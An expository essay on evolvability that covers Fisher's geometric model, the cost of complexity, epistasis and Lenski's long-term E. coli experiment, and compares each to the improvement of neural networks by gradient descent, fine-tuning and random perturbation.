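# Whether learned systems become easier or harder to improve as they grow complex

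## What does it mean for a system to be easy or hard to improve?

Evolvability is the capacity of a system to produce heritable changes that improve it. Biologists use the term for how readily organisms produce useful variants for natural selection to act on. Engineers encountered the same property when they tried to evolve computer programs by random alteration and selection. It also matters for large neural networks, which developers keep modifying long after they can do many things well. Evolvability is distinct from present performance. Bourrat, Deaven and Villegas (2024), in *Evolvability*, point to cases in which greater evolvability seems to reduce organisms' fitness, their success at surviving and reproducing. Biologists disagree about whether evolvability rises or falls as a system grows more complex, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it in large language models,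 the networks that learn to predict text.

### Genotypes, phenotypes and landscapes

An organism's genotype is its inherited information, for most purposes the sequence of its DNA. Its phenotype is the anatomy, chemistry and behaviour that develop from that information. Mutation changes the genotype regardless of what the organism needs, and selection favours the variants whose phenotypes leave more offspring. Selection acts on DNA only through the phenotype, so whether it favours a mutation depends partly on the rule that connects genotype to phenotype, which biologists call the genotype-phenotype map.

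A single mutation may affect several traits (pleiotropy), and its effect may depend on which other mutations are already present (epistasis). Many mutations have no visible effect. Robustness is the tendency of a system to keep working the same way when something alters its parts. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, measure a genotype's robustness as the fraction of its neighbours (the genotypes one mutation away) that have the same phenotype. Genotypes that share a phenotype and connect through single mutations form a neutral network, which is unrelated to a neural network. A lineage can drift across a neutral network without outward change and end up next to phenotypes that were out of reach from where it started.

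The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. It gives every possible genotype a height equal to its fitness and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. When selection is strong and mutations are rare, a population climbs one mutation at a time and stops where no neighbour is higher. If the effects of mutations add up, there is one peak and every step towards it leads uphill, so a population five mutations short of the top can take them in any of 120 orders. With epistasis, a mutation that helps in one genotype can be harmful in another. The landscape may have several peaks as a result, and a population can get stuck on a low one.

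### The same picture for neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training requires a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) explains that the training algorithm computes how much the loss would change if each weight rose by a tiny amount, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent. The loss forms a landscape like the fitness landscape, except that the best points are valleys instead of peaks. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly. The gradient provides information about which direction to move, which mutation lacks, and this difference matters more as the number of dimensions grows.

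Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and trains the model broadly on very large amounts of data. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower task or behaviour, either by adjusting all the weights or by learning a small add-on. The most common add-on is LoRA, which adds a correction to each weight matrix, using far fewer trainable values than the matrix contains. Model editing changes weights directly to alter one fact or behaviour, such as the name the model gives for a country's president. A perturbation is any small change to the weights, often random noise.

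Fine-tuning may add less to a model than its name suggests. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) replaced LoRA with a single constant vector per layer, the same for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. They conclude that the pretrained models already had the abilities and the vectors only activated them. But the success of a constant vector doesn't by itself prove that an ability was already there. When they reduced a trained LoRA to its constant part, it kept 74% of the gain even on arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables, which no model could have known beforehand.

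The biological terms have rough equivalents in networks:

| Biology | Neural networks | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights, or the training recipe | Weights vary continuously; DNA changes in discrete steps |
| Phenotype | The network's behaviour | Developers usually test only a small part of it |
| Genotype-phenotype map | Parameter-function map | Training can count as development if the recipe is the genotype |
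| Mutation | Perturbation, gradient step or edit | Only the random perturbation is blind |
| Selection | Keeping changes that score better | A developer chooses the score |
| Fitness landscape | Loss landscape | Low loss corresponds to high fitness |
| Pleiotropy | One change altering several abilities | Networks have no agreed list of separate abilities |

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. The two candidates for the genotype come from *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), which tested small models that reproduce either by copying and mutating their weights or by writing a program that trains their offspring. How far the equivalences extend is unsettled. In *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025), Michael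 Desai writes only that there "may be precise connections" between evolution and the training of large models.

### Where the question came from

In *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, Crother and Murray (2019) traced the word "evolvability" to 1931, when the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson listed it among nine characteristics of living things. Thomson meant little more by it than the ability to evolve. Most of the 47 uses Crother and Murray found from the 1970s concerned machine learning.

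The modern question owes much to a failed experiment in computing. In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve working programs by mutating their code and selecting the best. The mutations effectively randomised what the programs did, and nothing improved. Koza succeeded in 1992 by treating each program as a tree of nested operations and exchanging whole branches between programs. In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996), Wagner and Altenberg applied the lesson to biology, arguing that mutation and selection improve a complex system only if its genotype encodes it so that random changes are sometimes useful. Organisms evidently meet this condition, and Wagner and Altenberg asked how they came to meet it.

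Friedberg's difficulty persists. One of Hintze's self-replicating models had a genotype of 1,791 bytes, nearly all of it program code. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and all the others failed to reproduce. One failed because a few letters in a file name were wrong.

Wagner and Altenberg distinguished variation, the differences actually present in a population, from variability, the propensity to vary. They compared variability to solubility, which sugar has even when dry. Evolvability is also a propensity, so researchers have to induce changes to measure it. This is harder for biologists because, as Wagner and Altenberg noted, they cannot swap in a different genetic system that produces the same phenotype and compare the two. Neural network researchers can copy a model as often as they like and change each copy differently.

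Definitions of evolvability still vary, chiefly over whether the variation must be useful. Wagner and Altenberg define it as the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants. Kirschner and Gerhart (1998), in *Evolvability*, define it as the capacity to generate heritable phenotypic variation, whether or not that variation is useful. *The causes of evolvability and their evolution* requires the variation to be both heritable and adaptive. Srivastava and colleagues report that researchers studying genotype-phenotype maps measure evolvability by counting the different phenotypes a mutation can reach. Quantitative geneticists look instead at the variation a population already has. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, describe a measure that divides a trait's heritable variance by the square of its mean, which gives the expected proportional change per generation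 under a standard strength of selection. The median for traits of body form is 0.23%, a rate at which such a trait would take about 300 generations to double.

The same system can count as easy to improve under one definition and hard under another. A network whose behaviour changes wildly with every perturbation, almost always for the worse, would rank high on Kirschner and Gerhart's definition because it generates plenty of variation. Only the stricter definition, which requires that the changes improve something, is useful to a developer who wants a better model.

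### What "more complex" can mean

A system can be more complex because it has more parts, such as traits or genes in an organism or weights in a network. It can also be more complex because it has adapted for longer, through more generations of selection for organisms or more training for models. Or it can have accumulated more modifications, as when mutations become established one after another in a lineage, or when developers repeatedly edit and fine-tune the same model.

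A system can be complex because it has many parts, because it has had a lot of training, or because it has been edited many times, and these vary separately. Bacteria have far fewer parts than mammals, though both lineages have been evolving for equally long. Doubling a model's training data doesn't change its number of weights, and making a thousand edits to a finished model adds no weights and very little training. So evidence that large models adapt easily is not evidence that heavily edited ones do. These meanings of complexity are easy to confuse in practice because developers often train larger models on more data.

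### Four measures of ease

The share of changes that help is the most literal measure of evolvability. For networks, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, call it solution density and define it as

$$\delta(m) = P\,[\,s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, s for its score on a task, ε for random noise added to every weight and m for the margin of improvement required. If 30 of 1,000 noisy copies of a model beat the original by at least five points, the solution density at that margin is 3%. The result depends on the amount of noise as well as on the model.

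The size of the gain is a separate matter, since a system may have many helpful changes open to it, all of them tiny.

Improving one ability can damage others because of pleiotropy, in which a single gene or parameter affects several traits. Gan and Isola found that the perturbations that most improved a model on one task tended to make it worse on others. When training on something new destroys earlier abilities, this is called catastrophic forgetting. Quantitative geneticists account for the problem with what Pélabon and colleagues call conditional evolvability, which is how far one trait can still evolve if the traits genetically tied to it must not change.

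The remaining measure is how much effort each unit of improvement takes, counted in generations, training examples or computing time. When a network needs more and more effort to learn new material, it has plasticity loss, which can occur even if the network forgets nothing.

A system can be easy to improve by one of these measures and hard by another. Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*, took five strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin through a different mutation, and exposed them to lethal doses of four related drugs. Strains that initially tolerated a drug better tended to produce resistant mutants more often, but those mutants gained less resistance. These strains were therefore easier to improve when measured by the share of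 helpful mutations, but harder when measured by the size of the gain. This is probably because a strain already close to surviving the dose needs only a small increase in resistance, which more mutations can provide. However, the correlation between initial tolerance and the rate of resistant mutants was weak (0.44) and could easily be due to chance, and some strains produced no mutants resistant to a given drug.

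### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between a system's present performance and the best performance it could reach. Headroom shrinks as the system improves, and this can be mistaken for a decline in evolvability.

A model can appear to become much harder to improve even when it responds to training exactly as it did before. Suppose each unit of training effort halves the number of wrong answers on a test. Raising the score from 50% to 90% then takes about 2.3 units, and raising it from 90% to 95% takes one. The first stage gains 40 percentage points and the second gains 5, so the gain per unit of effort falls from about 17 points to 5.

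The ceiling may also be below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for three questions in every hundred, a perfect model scores 97%. Going from 50% to 90% then closes 85% of the gap to that ceiling, and going from 90% to 95% closes 71%, so the two gains are much closer in size than they are in raw points (40 and 5). This measure can still mislead, because the remaining questions may be harder. It is better to compare two systems that start with the same score on a task where both have plenty of room to improve.

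In a toy experiment, Gan and Isola tested whether any of 1,000 random perturbations to a small network's weights would help it continue a straight line. None helped when the network was untrained, because small changes to the weights barely affected its output. Some helped when it had been trained on many kinds of curve. None helped when it had been trained only on straight lines, because its predictions were already almost perfect. Solution density can therefore be near zero either because a network hasn't learned anything or because it already does the task almost perfectly.

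Chance can also make it look as though improvement gets harder. Sánchez-Maroto and colleagues describe an argument from regression to the mean that if a mutation's effect varies at random between genotypes, the fittest genotypes will on average gain relatively less from it, even without a general law that improvement gets harder.

### Two expectations

One view is that complex systems can become better at improving because they acquire modularity, with dense connections inside each part and few between parts. In Wagner and Altenberg's example, experimenters switched on a fruit-fly gene called *eyeless* in the wrong places, and complete eyes grew on wings, legs and antennae. This suggests that evolution can alter where an eye grows without redesigning the eye. Robustness could also help by letting mutations accumulate unseen until conditions change and some of them prove useful, as Pélabon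 and colleagues explain. The opposing view is that epistasis, the interaction between changes, stalls improvement. Each new change has to work with all the earlier ones, so the more changes a system has accumulated, the more the next one can disrupt. Experiments on microbes commonly find that fitter strains gain less from further evolution. Both views allow for interactions between parts, but they differ over how far those interactions spread beyond the part that changes and whether a growing system can keep them contained.

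## Does having more parts make improvement slower?

In 1930 Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, gave a geometric argument which implies that having more parts makes improvement slower. He pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation as a jump in a random direction. The more dimensions there are, the less likely a random jump is to land closer to the best combination of traits. According to Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher’s Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, biologists made little use of the argument until the 1990s. It has since become a standard model of adaptation. But it describes random changes, and neural networks mostly learn by following a gradient.

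### Fisher's geometric model

Suppose an organism has n independent traits, each with a best value. The optimum is the point where every trait has its best value, and the organism is at distance z from it. Fitness depends only on this distance. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, which changes every trait at least slightly. The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

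Let θ be the angle between the jump and the straight line to the optimum. By the law of cosines, the new distance z′ satisfies

$$z'^2 = z^2 - 2zr\cos\theta + r^2$$

so the mutation helps only when cos θ is greater than r/(2z). A jump that points slightly towards the optimum may still fail, because its sideways part carries the organism away and its forward part has to make up for that.

In a space with many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the line that leads to the optimum. The squared cosines of a direction with n perpendicular axes add up to one, so the average value of cos²θ is 1/n and a typical cos θ is about 1/√n in size. With ten or more traits, √n·cos θ closely follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as simulations in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) confirm. The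 chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

$$P = 1 - \Phi(x), \qquad x = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For mutations one tenth as long as the distance to the optimum (r = 0.1z), this gives:

| Traits (n) | x | Chance that a mutation helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 3 in 10 million |

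With 10,000 traits, a jump has to move forward by at least 0.005z to offset its sideways movement, but a typical jump moves forward or backward by only 0.001z.

Very small mutations avoid the problem because their chance of being an improvement approaches one half as their size, r, approaches zero, however many traits there are. Fisher concluded that complex organisms adapt mainly through small mutations.

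The distance z matters as much as the number of traits. If mutations stay the same size, moving ten times closer to the optimum raises x by as much as having 100 times as many traits. An organism with 100 traits that starts with a 31% chance of improvement has a chance of 3 in 10 million once it has covered nine tenths of the distance. Tenaillon cites experiments on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, in which up to 20% of mutations helped very unfit strains, but researchers found none that helped very fit ones. A low share of helpful changes can therefore result from being close to the optimum rather than from having many parts.

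### The cost of complexity

Fisher's argument doesn't account for helpful mutations disappearing by chance. A new mutation starts in one individual, which may die without offspring however fit it is. If a mutation raises fitness by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading through the population is about 2s, so a mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance. Motoo Kimura showed in 1983 that this changes Fisher's conclusion. The smallest mutations are the most likely to be helpful, but they usually vanish, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

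In 2000 H. Allen Orr combined Fisher's geometry with Kimura's point to calculate how fast a population adapts. The expected progress per mutation is the chance that a mutation helps, times the chance that a helpful mutation spreads, times the distance gained by one that does spread. The distance gained is proportional to r/√n when x is small, and smaller still when x is large. This factor enters twice, because the gain determines both the chance of spreading and the progress made afterwards. Multiplying the two factors gives 1/n. With time counted in mutations, the result is

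$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\frac{2r^2}{n}\,M(x)\,z$$

where M(x) starts at one half and falls steadily as x rises. Since x also grows with n, the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n when the size of mutations is fixed. For r = 0.1z, going from 10 traits to 100 makes adaptation about 18 times slower, and going from 100 to 1,000 makes it slower by a further factor of about 110. Orr called this the cost of complexity.

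Complex organisms still adapt more slowly when each organism has the best mutation size for its number of traits. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* puts the best value of x at about 0.95 for any number of traits, which corresponds to a mutation length of 1.9z/√n. Putting this length into Orr's formula gives a maximum rate proportional to 1/n², because complex organisms then also take shorter steps.

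More traits can also lower the level at which improvement stops. In a finite population, slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread by chance, so the population settles a little below the optimum. Tenaillon gives the loss as about 1/(4N) of fitness per trait, where N is the effective population size. With 100 traits and an effective population of 1,000, the loss is about 2.5%. A developer who judges changes to a model by a noisy test runs a similar risk, because some harmful changes will pass.

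### How many traits does a mutation affect?

Orr assumed that every mutation affects every trait, that the total size of a mutation doesn't depend on the number of traits, and that the optimum stays fixed. In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) wrote that there was little evidence on whether more complex organisms adapt more slowly in nature.

Measurements suggest that most mutations affect only a few traits. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) reviews a 2010 comparison of yeast, nematode worms and mice by Wang, Liao and Zhang. Deleting the median yeast gene detectably changed 7 of 279 features of the cell's form. The median was 4 of 44 traits for nematode genes and 6 of 308 for mouse genes. These counts may be too low, because experiments miss small effects. Zhang considers a trait in which a 1% change alters fitness by 0.1%.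 In a population of a million, selection could act on a 0.001% change in that trait, which almost no measurement would detect.

Limited pleiotropy, where each mutation affects only some traits, reduces the slowdown from having more traits but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a change in the environment puts one of an organism's 1,000 traits off target, and mutations are again a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum. If every mutation affects every trait, 6% of mutations help. If instead the traits form 100 modules of ten and each mutation affects only one module, one mutation in 100 lands in the right module and 44% of those help, so only 0.4% of all mutations help. But each helpful mutation moves the organism about 17 times as far toward the optimum, because its effect isn't spread over 1,000 traits. By Orr's reasoning, the modular organism adapts about 21 times faster. Its rate of adaptation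 still falls as 1/n, because adding modules makes a mutation less likely to land in the right one.

The assumption about mutation size matters too. Zhang writes the total size of a mutation as proportional to n^b, where n is the number of traits it affects. Orr's assumption corresponds to b = 0. If a mutation's effect on each trait is the same however many traits it affects, b is 0.5, and the rate of adaptation falls much more slowly. The measured values are higher still, about 0.60 for the form of yeast cells and 0.72 for a set of traits in the plant *Arabidopsis*. When b is above 0.5, adaptation is fastest when mutations affect an intermediate number of traits. Zhang concludes that complexity slows adaptation much less than Orr calculated and may even speed it up, but it is unclear whether mutations in real organisms affect more or fewer traits than is best.

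These models fix the number of traits in advance, but Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011) let it evolve in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*. They selected small neural networks, with between 4 and 19 nodes, for how well their output matched a target curve, and made the task harder by using curves with more bends. The networks changed only by random mutation of their weights, without a gradient. Le Nagard and colleagues measured a network's complexity by mutating it many times and counting the independent ways its output varied.

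Mutations in the evolved networks came to affect only some traits, so they could adjust one part of the curve without spoiling the others. Complexity depended mainly on how demanding the curve was. Networks of different sizes reached similar complexity on the same curve, and the larger ones fit it better. So having more nodes didn't hinder improvement the way Fisher's model would predict if every node counted as a trait. However, these networks were tiny, with only one input and one output each.

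### Moving and conflicting targets

Complex organisms, meaning those with more traits, take smaller steps towards a fixed optimum. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* (Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp, 2014) found that they took larger steps in simulations where the optimum shifted gradually. More complex organisms wait longer for a helpful mutation, and by the time one appears the optimum has moved far enough away for a large jump to help. The larger steps didn't make up for the delay, so complex organisms still went extinct sooner on average and could tolerate only slower environmental change.

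Conflict over the target is a separate obstacle to improvement. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) models two optima that differ in only one trait. Each mutation spreads if it brings the organism closer to one of them, chosen at random. Every other trait also stays away from its best value, because mutations that help with the disputed trait disturb the rest. The total distance from the optimum grows roughly as √n, where n is the number of traits. When each mutation affects only one trait, the undisputed traits reach their best values and no longer add to this distance.

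### Why gradient descent escapes most of the cost

When a network's weights take a short step of length r, the loss falls by about r·g·cos θ, where g is the steepness of the slope and θ is now the angle between the step and the steepest downhill direction. A gradient step has cos θ = 1. Half of all random steps increase the loss, and among the half that reduce it, the average value of cos θ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

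A random step that reduces the loss achieves on average 8% of the reduction from an equally long gradient step when there are 100 weights, 0.8% when there are 10,000, and about one part in 40,000 when there are a billion. Calculating the gradient takes only a few times as much computation as calculating the loss, however many weights there are. Estimating the gradient by changing one weight at a time would take a billion trials for a system with a billion weights.

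In Fisher's model, fitness falls equally in every direction from the optimum, so the gradient points straight at it. If the optimum is a distance z away, a step along the gradient improves fitness whenever it is shorter than 2z, and a step of length z reaches the optimum. This is true for any number of dimensions n.

Real loss landscapes are steeper in some directions than in others, which limits how large a step gradient descent can take. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss curves 100 times as sharply along one as along the other. A step size that corrects the sharp direction in one step closes only 1% of the remaining distance in the shallow direction, so closing 99% of that distance takes about 460 steps. With twice that step size, gradient descent would overshoot in the sharp direction and fail to converge. The delay comes from the ratio between the curvatures, so adding weights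 lengthens it only if doing so increases the ratio.

Noise in the gradient brings back part of Fisher's problem. Developers estimate the gradient from a sample of training examples, so each step contains a random error. If the error in each weight has a typical size σ, the total error across n weights has a length of about σ√n, which in a large network can exceed the length of the true gradient. Like a random mutation, this error points mostly at right angles to the direction of improvement. Averaging over 100 times as many independent examples makes the error ten times smaller but takes more computation.

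The gradient also gives information only about the loss that developers choose, and only at the network's current parameters, so pleiotropy can still harm abilities that this loss doesn't measure. Some choices, such as which data to collect or how many layers to build, have no convenient gradient. Developers still have to make these choices by trial and error or from their own understanding, so the number of options can matter again.

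### Parameter count and effective dimension

Even for blind changes, the number of traits can be far smaller than the number of weights. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of its weights. Any combination with the right sum is perfect, so the optimum is a surface instead of a single point, and moving along it does no harm. Only the direction that changes the sum matters, whether the network has ten weights or a billion.

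In less extreme cases, every direction matters somewhat but a few matter far more than the rest. Tenaillon gives a formula for the effective number of dimensions:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here λᵢ measures how strongly mutation and selection together act along direction i. If all 10,000 directions matter equally, n_e is 10,000. If ten of them matter 1,000 times as much as each of the others, n_e is about 40.

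Estimates for organisms are small compared with their thousands of genes. Tenaillon reports about 3 for a nematode, 9 and 26 for *E. coli*, and 10 and 40 for two viruses. These estimates are a poor guide to which organism is more complex, because they came from different methods and implausibly rank viruses above a worm.

Gröger and colleagues found that one constant vector per layer can match LoRA, which suggests that many useful changes to a neural network need far fewer directions than the network has weights. Adding weights also needn't make random improvement harder. If the noise in each weight stays the same size and the new weights only add directions that don't affect the score, the network moves just as far as before in the directions that do. Random perturbations sometimes improve large pretrained models, which would be nearly impossible if each of their billions of weights acted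 as a separate trait, unless the noise were tiny.

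## Do interactions between improvements slow progress or stop it?

Fisher's model has a single peak, so a population below it always has some helpful mutation available, however rare. Epistasis, or interaction between mutations, can remove that guarantee. Progress slows when earlier improvements make later ones less helpful, and it can stop when they make later ones harmful.

### Magnitude and sign epistasis

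Suppose two mutations each raise fitness by 10% on their own. If they act independently, an organism with both is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as fit as the original. Epistasis is any departure from this 21% gain:

| Gain from both mutations | Effect of adding the second | Type of epistasis |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 10% gain | None |
| 14% | 3.6% gain | Magnitude |
| 5% | 4.5% loss | Reciprocal sign |

Magnitude epistasis changes the size of a mutation's effect but not its direction. With sign epistasis, a mutation that helps in one genotype is harmful in another. If two mutations each raise fitness by 10% alone but by only 5% together, each is harmful when the other is already present, which biologists call reciprocal sign epistasis. A population that acquires either mutation stops there, because adding the other would lower its fitness from 1.10 to 1.05.

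Sign epistasis can also affect only one of the two mutations. Suppose a weak mutation gives a 3% gain alone, a strong one gives 10%, and the pair gives 5%. The weak mutation is harmful once the strong one is present, but the strong one helps either way. A population that starts with the weak mutation can still reach the peak by gaining the strong one and then losing the weak one.

Reciprocal sign epistasis is a more serious obstacle when the combination is the best genotype. If two mutations each lower fitness by 5% alone but raise it by 20% together, a population that gains one mutation at a time, and keeps only those that raise fitness, will never acquire the pair. Edits to a language model could interact in any of these ways.

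Magnitude epistasis, in which mutations change the size of each other's effects but not whether they help or harm, can't by itself trap a population. The landscape has one peak and no step has to be undone, so climbing a landscape with N sites takes at most N steps. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) calls such landscapes smooth and shows that any search that makes small uphill changes finds their peak quickly.

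### The long-term experiment with *E. coli*

Richard Lenski and colleagues have kept twelve populations of *E. coli* in the same conditions for tens of thousands of generations. Each day they transfer 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where a limited supply of glucose lets the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later revive and compare bacteria from different times. To measure fitness, they grow an evolved population together with a reference strain whose colonies have a different colour, count both before and after, and divide the evolved population's growth rate by the reference strain's. A fitness of 1.5 means the evolved bacteria grow 50% faster than their ancestor when the two compete.

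Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With w for average fitness and t for the number of generations, they are a hyperbola and a power law:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad\qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

Both curves flatten with time, but the hyperbola can never exceed a fitness of 1.70, whereas the power law has no limit. Progress under the power law still becomes very slow. Fitness reaches 1.5 after about 13,700 generations but 2.0 only after about 286,000, which is nearly 120 years at the experiment's pace.

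The curves are similar over the generations used to fit them, so the better test is how well they predict later ones. When Wiser and colleagues fitted them to only the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola underestimated later fitness and the power law predicted it accurately. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations, because the other three no longer suited the standard test. Fitness rose an average of 5.1% between 40,000 and 60,000 generations. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. All nine populations improved in both halves of that period.

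These results make a ceiling near 1.70 very unlikely, but they can't rule out a ceiling altogether, because a curve with a distant limit could fit the same data. The new measurements also didn't detect any further slowing between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, perhaps because the expected change was too small to see with nine populations.

Wiser and colleagues also derived a power law from a model of how the bacteria evolve. The bacteria reproduce asexually, so lineages with different helpful mutations compete, and many of those mutations disappear when their lineages lose. Each helpful mutation that takes over reduces the benefit of later ones. Progress slows because these later mutations help less and take longer to spread.

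The fitted curve indicates how strong the slowdown is. Writing the power law as w = (bt + 1)^a and differentiating gives

$$\frac{1}{w}\frac{dw}{dt} = ab\,w^{-1/a}$$

Here a is 0.095, so the proportional rate of improvement is inversely proportional to fitness to the power of 10.5. Each 10% rise in fitness makes further progress about 2.7 times slower. If the rate is proportional to the square of the typical benefit, because of the two effects above, that benefit must shrink by about 40% for each 10% rise in fitness.

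The model correctly predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster. The pace of improvement therefore depends partly on the supply of mutations, even when each gain makes the next one smaller. The loss of language models also falls as a power law as developers use more computation, but the similar curves may have different causes.

### Diminishing returns

A slowing curve could also result from less room left to improve or fewer helpful mutations left to find. To separate these explanations, researchers put the same mutation into strains of different fitness. *Epistasis and evolution* (Johnson, Reddy and Desai, 2023) reviews many such experiments in which helpful mutations gave smaller benefits in fitter strains, a pattern called diminishing-returns epistasis. The benefit often falls in a straight line as fitness rises. In Lenski's populations, the slowdown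 came mainly from smaller benefits and less from a fall in the number of helpful mutations.

Even one improvement can reduce the scope for the next. In *Changes in the distribution of fitness effects and adaptive mutational spectra*, Aggeli, Li and Sherlock (2021) took three strains of yeast, each one helpful mutation away from a common ancestor. They used short DNA tags to follow individual lineages as the strains evolved further in the same conditions. The second round of mutations gave smaller gains, and detectable helpful mutations arose roughly 10 to 50 times less often than in the ancestor. Some of that fall may reflect the detection limit, since mutations whose benefit shrank below about 2% per generation would not have been counted.

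Whole-genome doubling was an exception to the trend. It sometimes happens in yeast cells with a single set of chromosomes, and in these conditions it gave a benefit of about 3–4% per generation. Aggeli and colleagues found that doubling helped the improved strains about as much as it helped the ancestor.

Harmful mutations can also do more damage as fitness rises. Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 91 mostly harmful mutations became more damaging, on average, over 10,000 generations of yeast evolution. Fewer of the mutations followed this pattern when the yeast evolved in a different environment. Individual mutations varied widely, and the effects of some didn't change. Studies of Lenski's bacteria found no comparable increase in average harm, although more genes became essential than stopped being essential.

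### How many small interactions produce a regular decline

Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, use a simple calculation to explain why thousands of arbitrary interactions between genes produce a straight line. They treat fitness as a sum of many contributions from genes and combinations of genes. In the simplest version, every contribution is an interaction worth either +1 or −1, and a mutation reverses the sign of each interaction it takes part in.

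Suppose there are 1,000 interactions and a mutation takes part in 5% of them. If 600 interactions are positive and 400 negative, the mutation will on average reverse 30 positive ones and 20 negative ones. Reversing a positive interaction costs 2 points and reversing a negative one gains 2, so the average result is a loss of 20 points. In general, the average effect of a mutation is

$$s = -2v\,(y - \bar{y})$$

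where v is the fraction of interactions it affects, y is the organism's fitness and ȳ is the average fitness of all possible genotypes. The actual effect varies around this average, because a mutation may happen to reverse more negative interactions than expected. In this example the standard deviation is about 14 points, which gives:

| Positive and negative interactions | Average effect of a mutation | Chance that it helps |
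|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0 | 50% |
| 600 and 400 | −20 | 7% |
| 700 and 300 | −40 | 0.2% |

A well-adapted organism has more favourable interactions than unfavourable ones, so a random change is more likely to damage a favourable interaction than to repair an unfavourable one. If a mutation also has a benefit of its own, the line shifts upwards. A mutation with a fixed benefit of 30 points would, on average, raise fitness by 30 points in the least fit of these organisms and by 10 in the next, but lower it by 10 in the fittest. The same straight line can therefore show magnitude epistasis, as the benefit shrinks, and then sign epistasis, as it turns into a harm.

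Adaptation can slow before a population runs out of useful sites. In Reddy and Desai's simulations with 400 sites, it slowed after only about ten mutations had become established. A more detailed version of their model also produces a power law over time, like the one in Lenski's experiment.

Reddy and Desai tested a more specific prediction, that mutations with steeper declines should also scatter more widely around their lines. In data on the 91 yeast mutations, the theory accounted for 42% of the differences in scatter, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. The theory applies when a mutation has many independent interactions and the genes it interacts with don't have very large effects of their own. If one or two of those genes dominate, a mutation's benefit can rise with fitness instead of falling.

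The calculation also assumes that changes are chosen without regard to the interactions they disturb, whereas gradient steps depend on those interactions. Reddy and Desai's result therefore applies better to random perturbations of a trained network than to further training.

### Does the decline affect every part of the system?

Epistasis is global when a mutation's effect depends mainly on the organism's overall fitness, and modular when it depends on which part of the organism has already changed. This matters for long-term progress because, under modular epistasis, improving one part can leave as much room as before to improve the others.

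Rojas Echenique, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants*, found evidence of both. They made 37 strains of yeast, each missing a different gene, and grouped most of them by the missing gene's functional module, a set of genes that work together. They then evolved 20 populations from each strain for 500 generations. Less fit strains generally improved faster, and initial fitness explained 46% of the variation in how much fitness the populations gained. The module of the missing gene explained a further 26%, and the particular gene another 16%. Chance during evolution accounted for only 9%, and measurement error for the rest.

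Some yeast strains that started with similar fitness improved by very different amounts. Five strains with defects in the elongator complex, which helps cells make proteins, began 12–14% less fit than normal yeast and gained only about 3%. Two strains with damage to central metabolism began 14–16% less fit and gained more than 9%. A model that used only initial fitness would have predicted similar gains for all of them.

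Most of the mutations that Rojas Echenique and colleagues examined also helped yeast that had never lost a gene, but others helped only because the gene was missing. In two modules, the evolved strains had come to depend on the defect, so restoring the gene would have reduced their fitness. This sign epistasis, produced by the population's own history, makes an early change hard to reverse. The researchers may have missed other cases, because they managed to restore the gene in only 100 of the 270 populations they tried.

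Aggeli and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in yeast. Their strains' first mutations had increased the activity of one of two signalling pathways that respond to nutrients. The next helpful mutation seldom altered the same pathway again but sometimes altered the other, and new kinds of improvement appeared in genes that help cells withstand stress.

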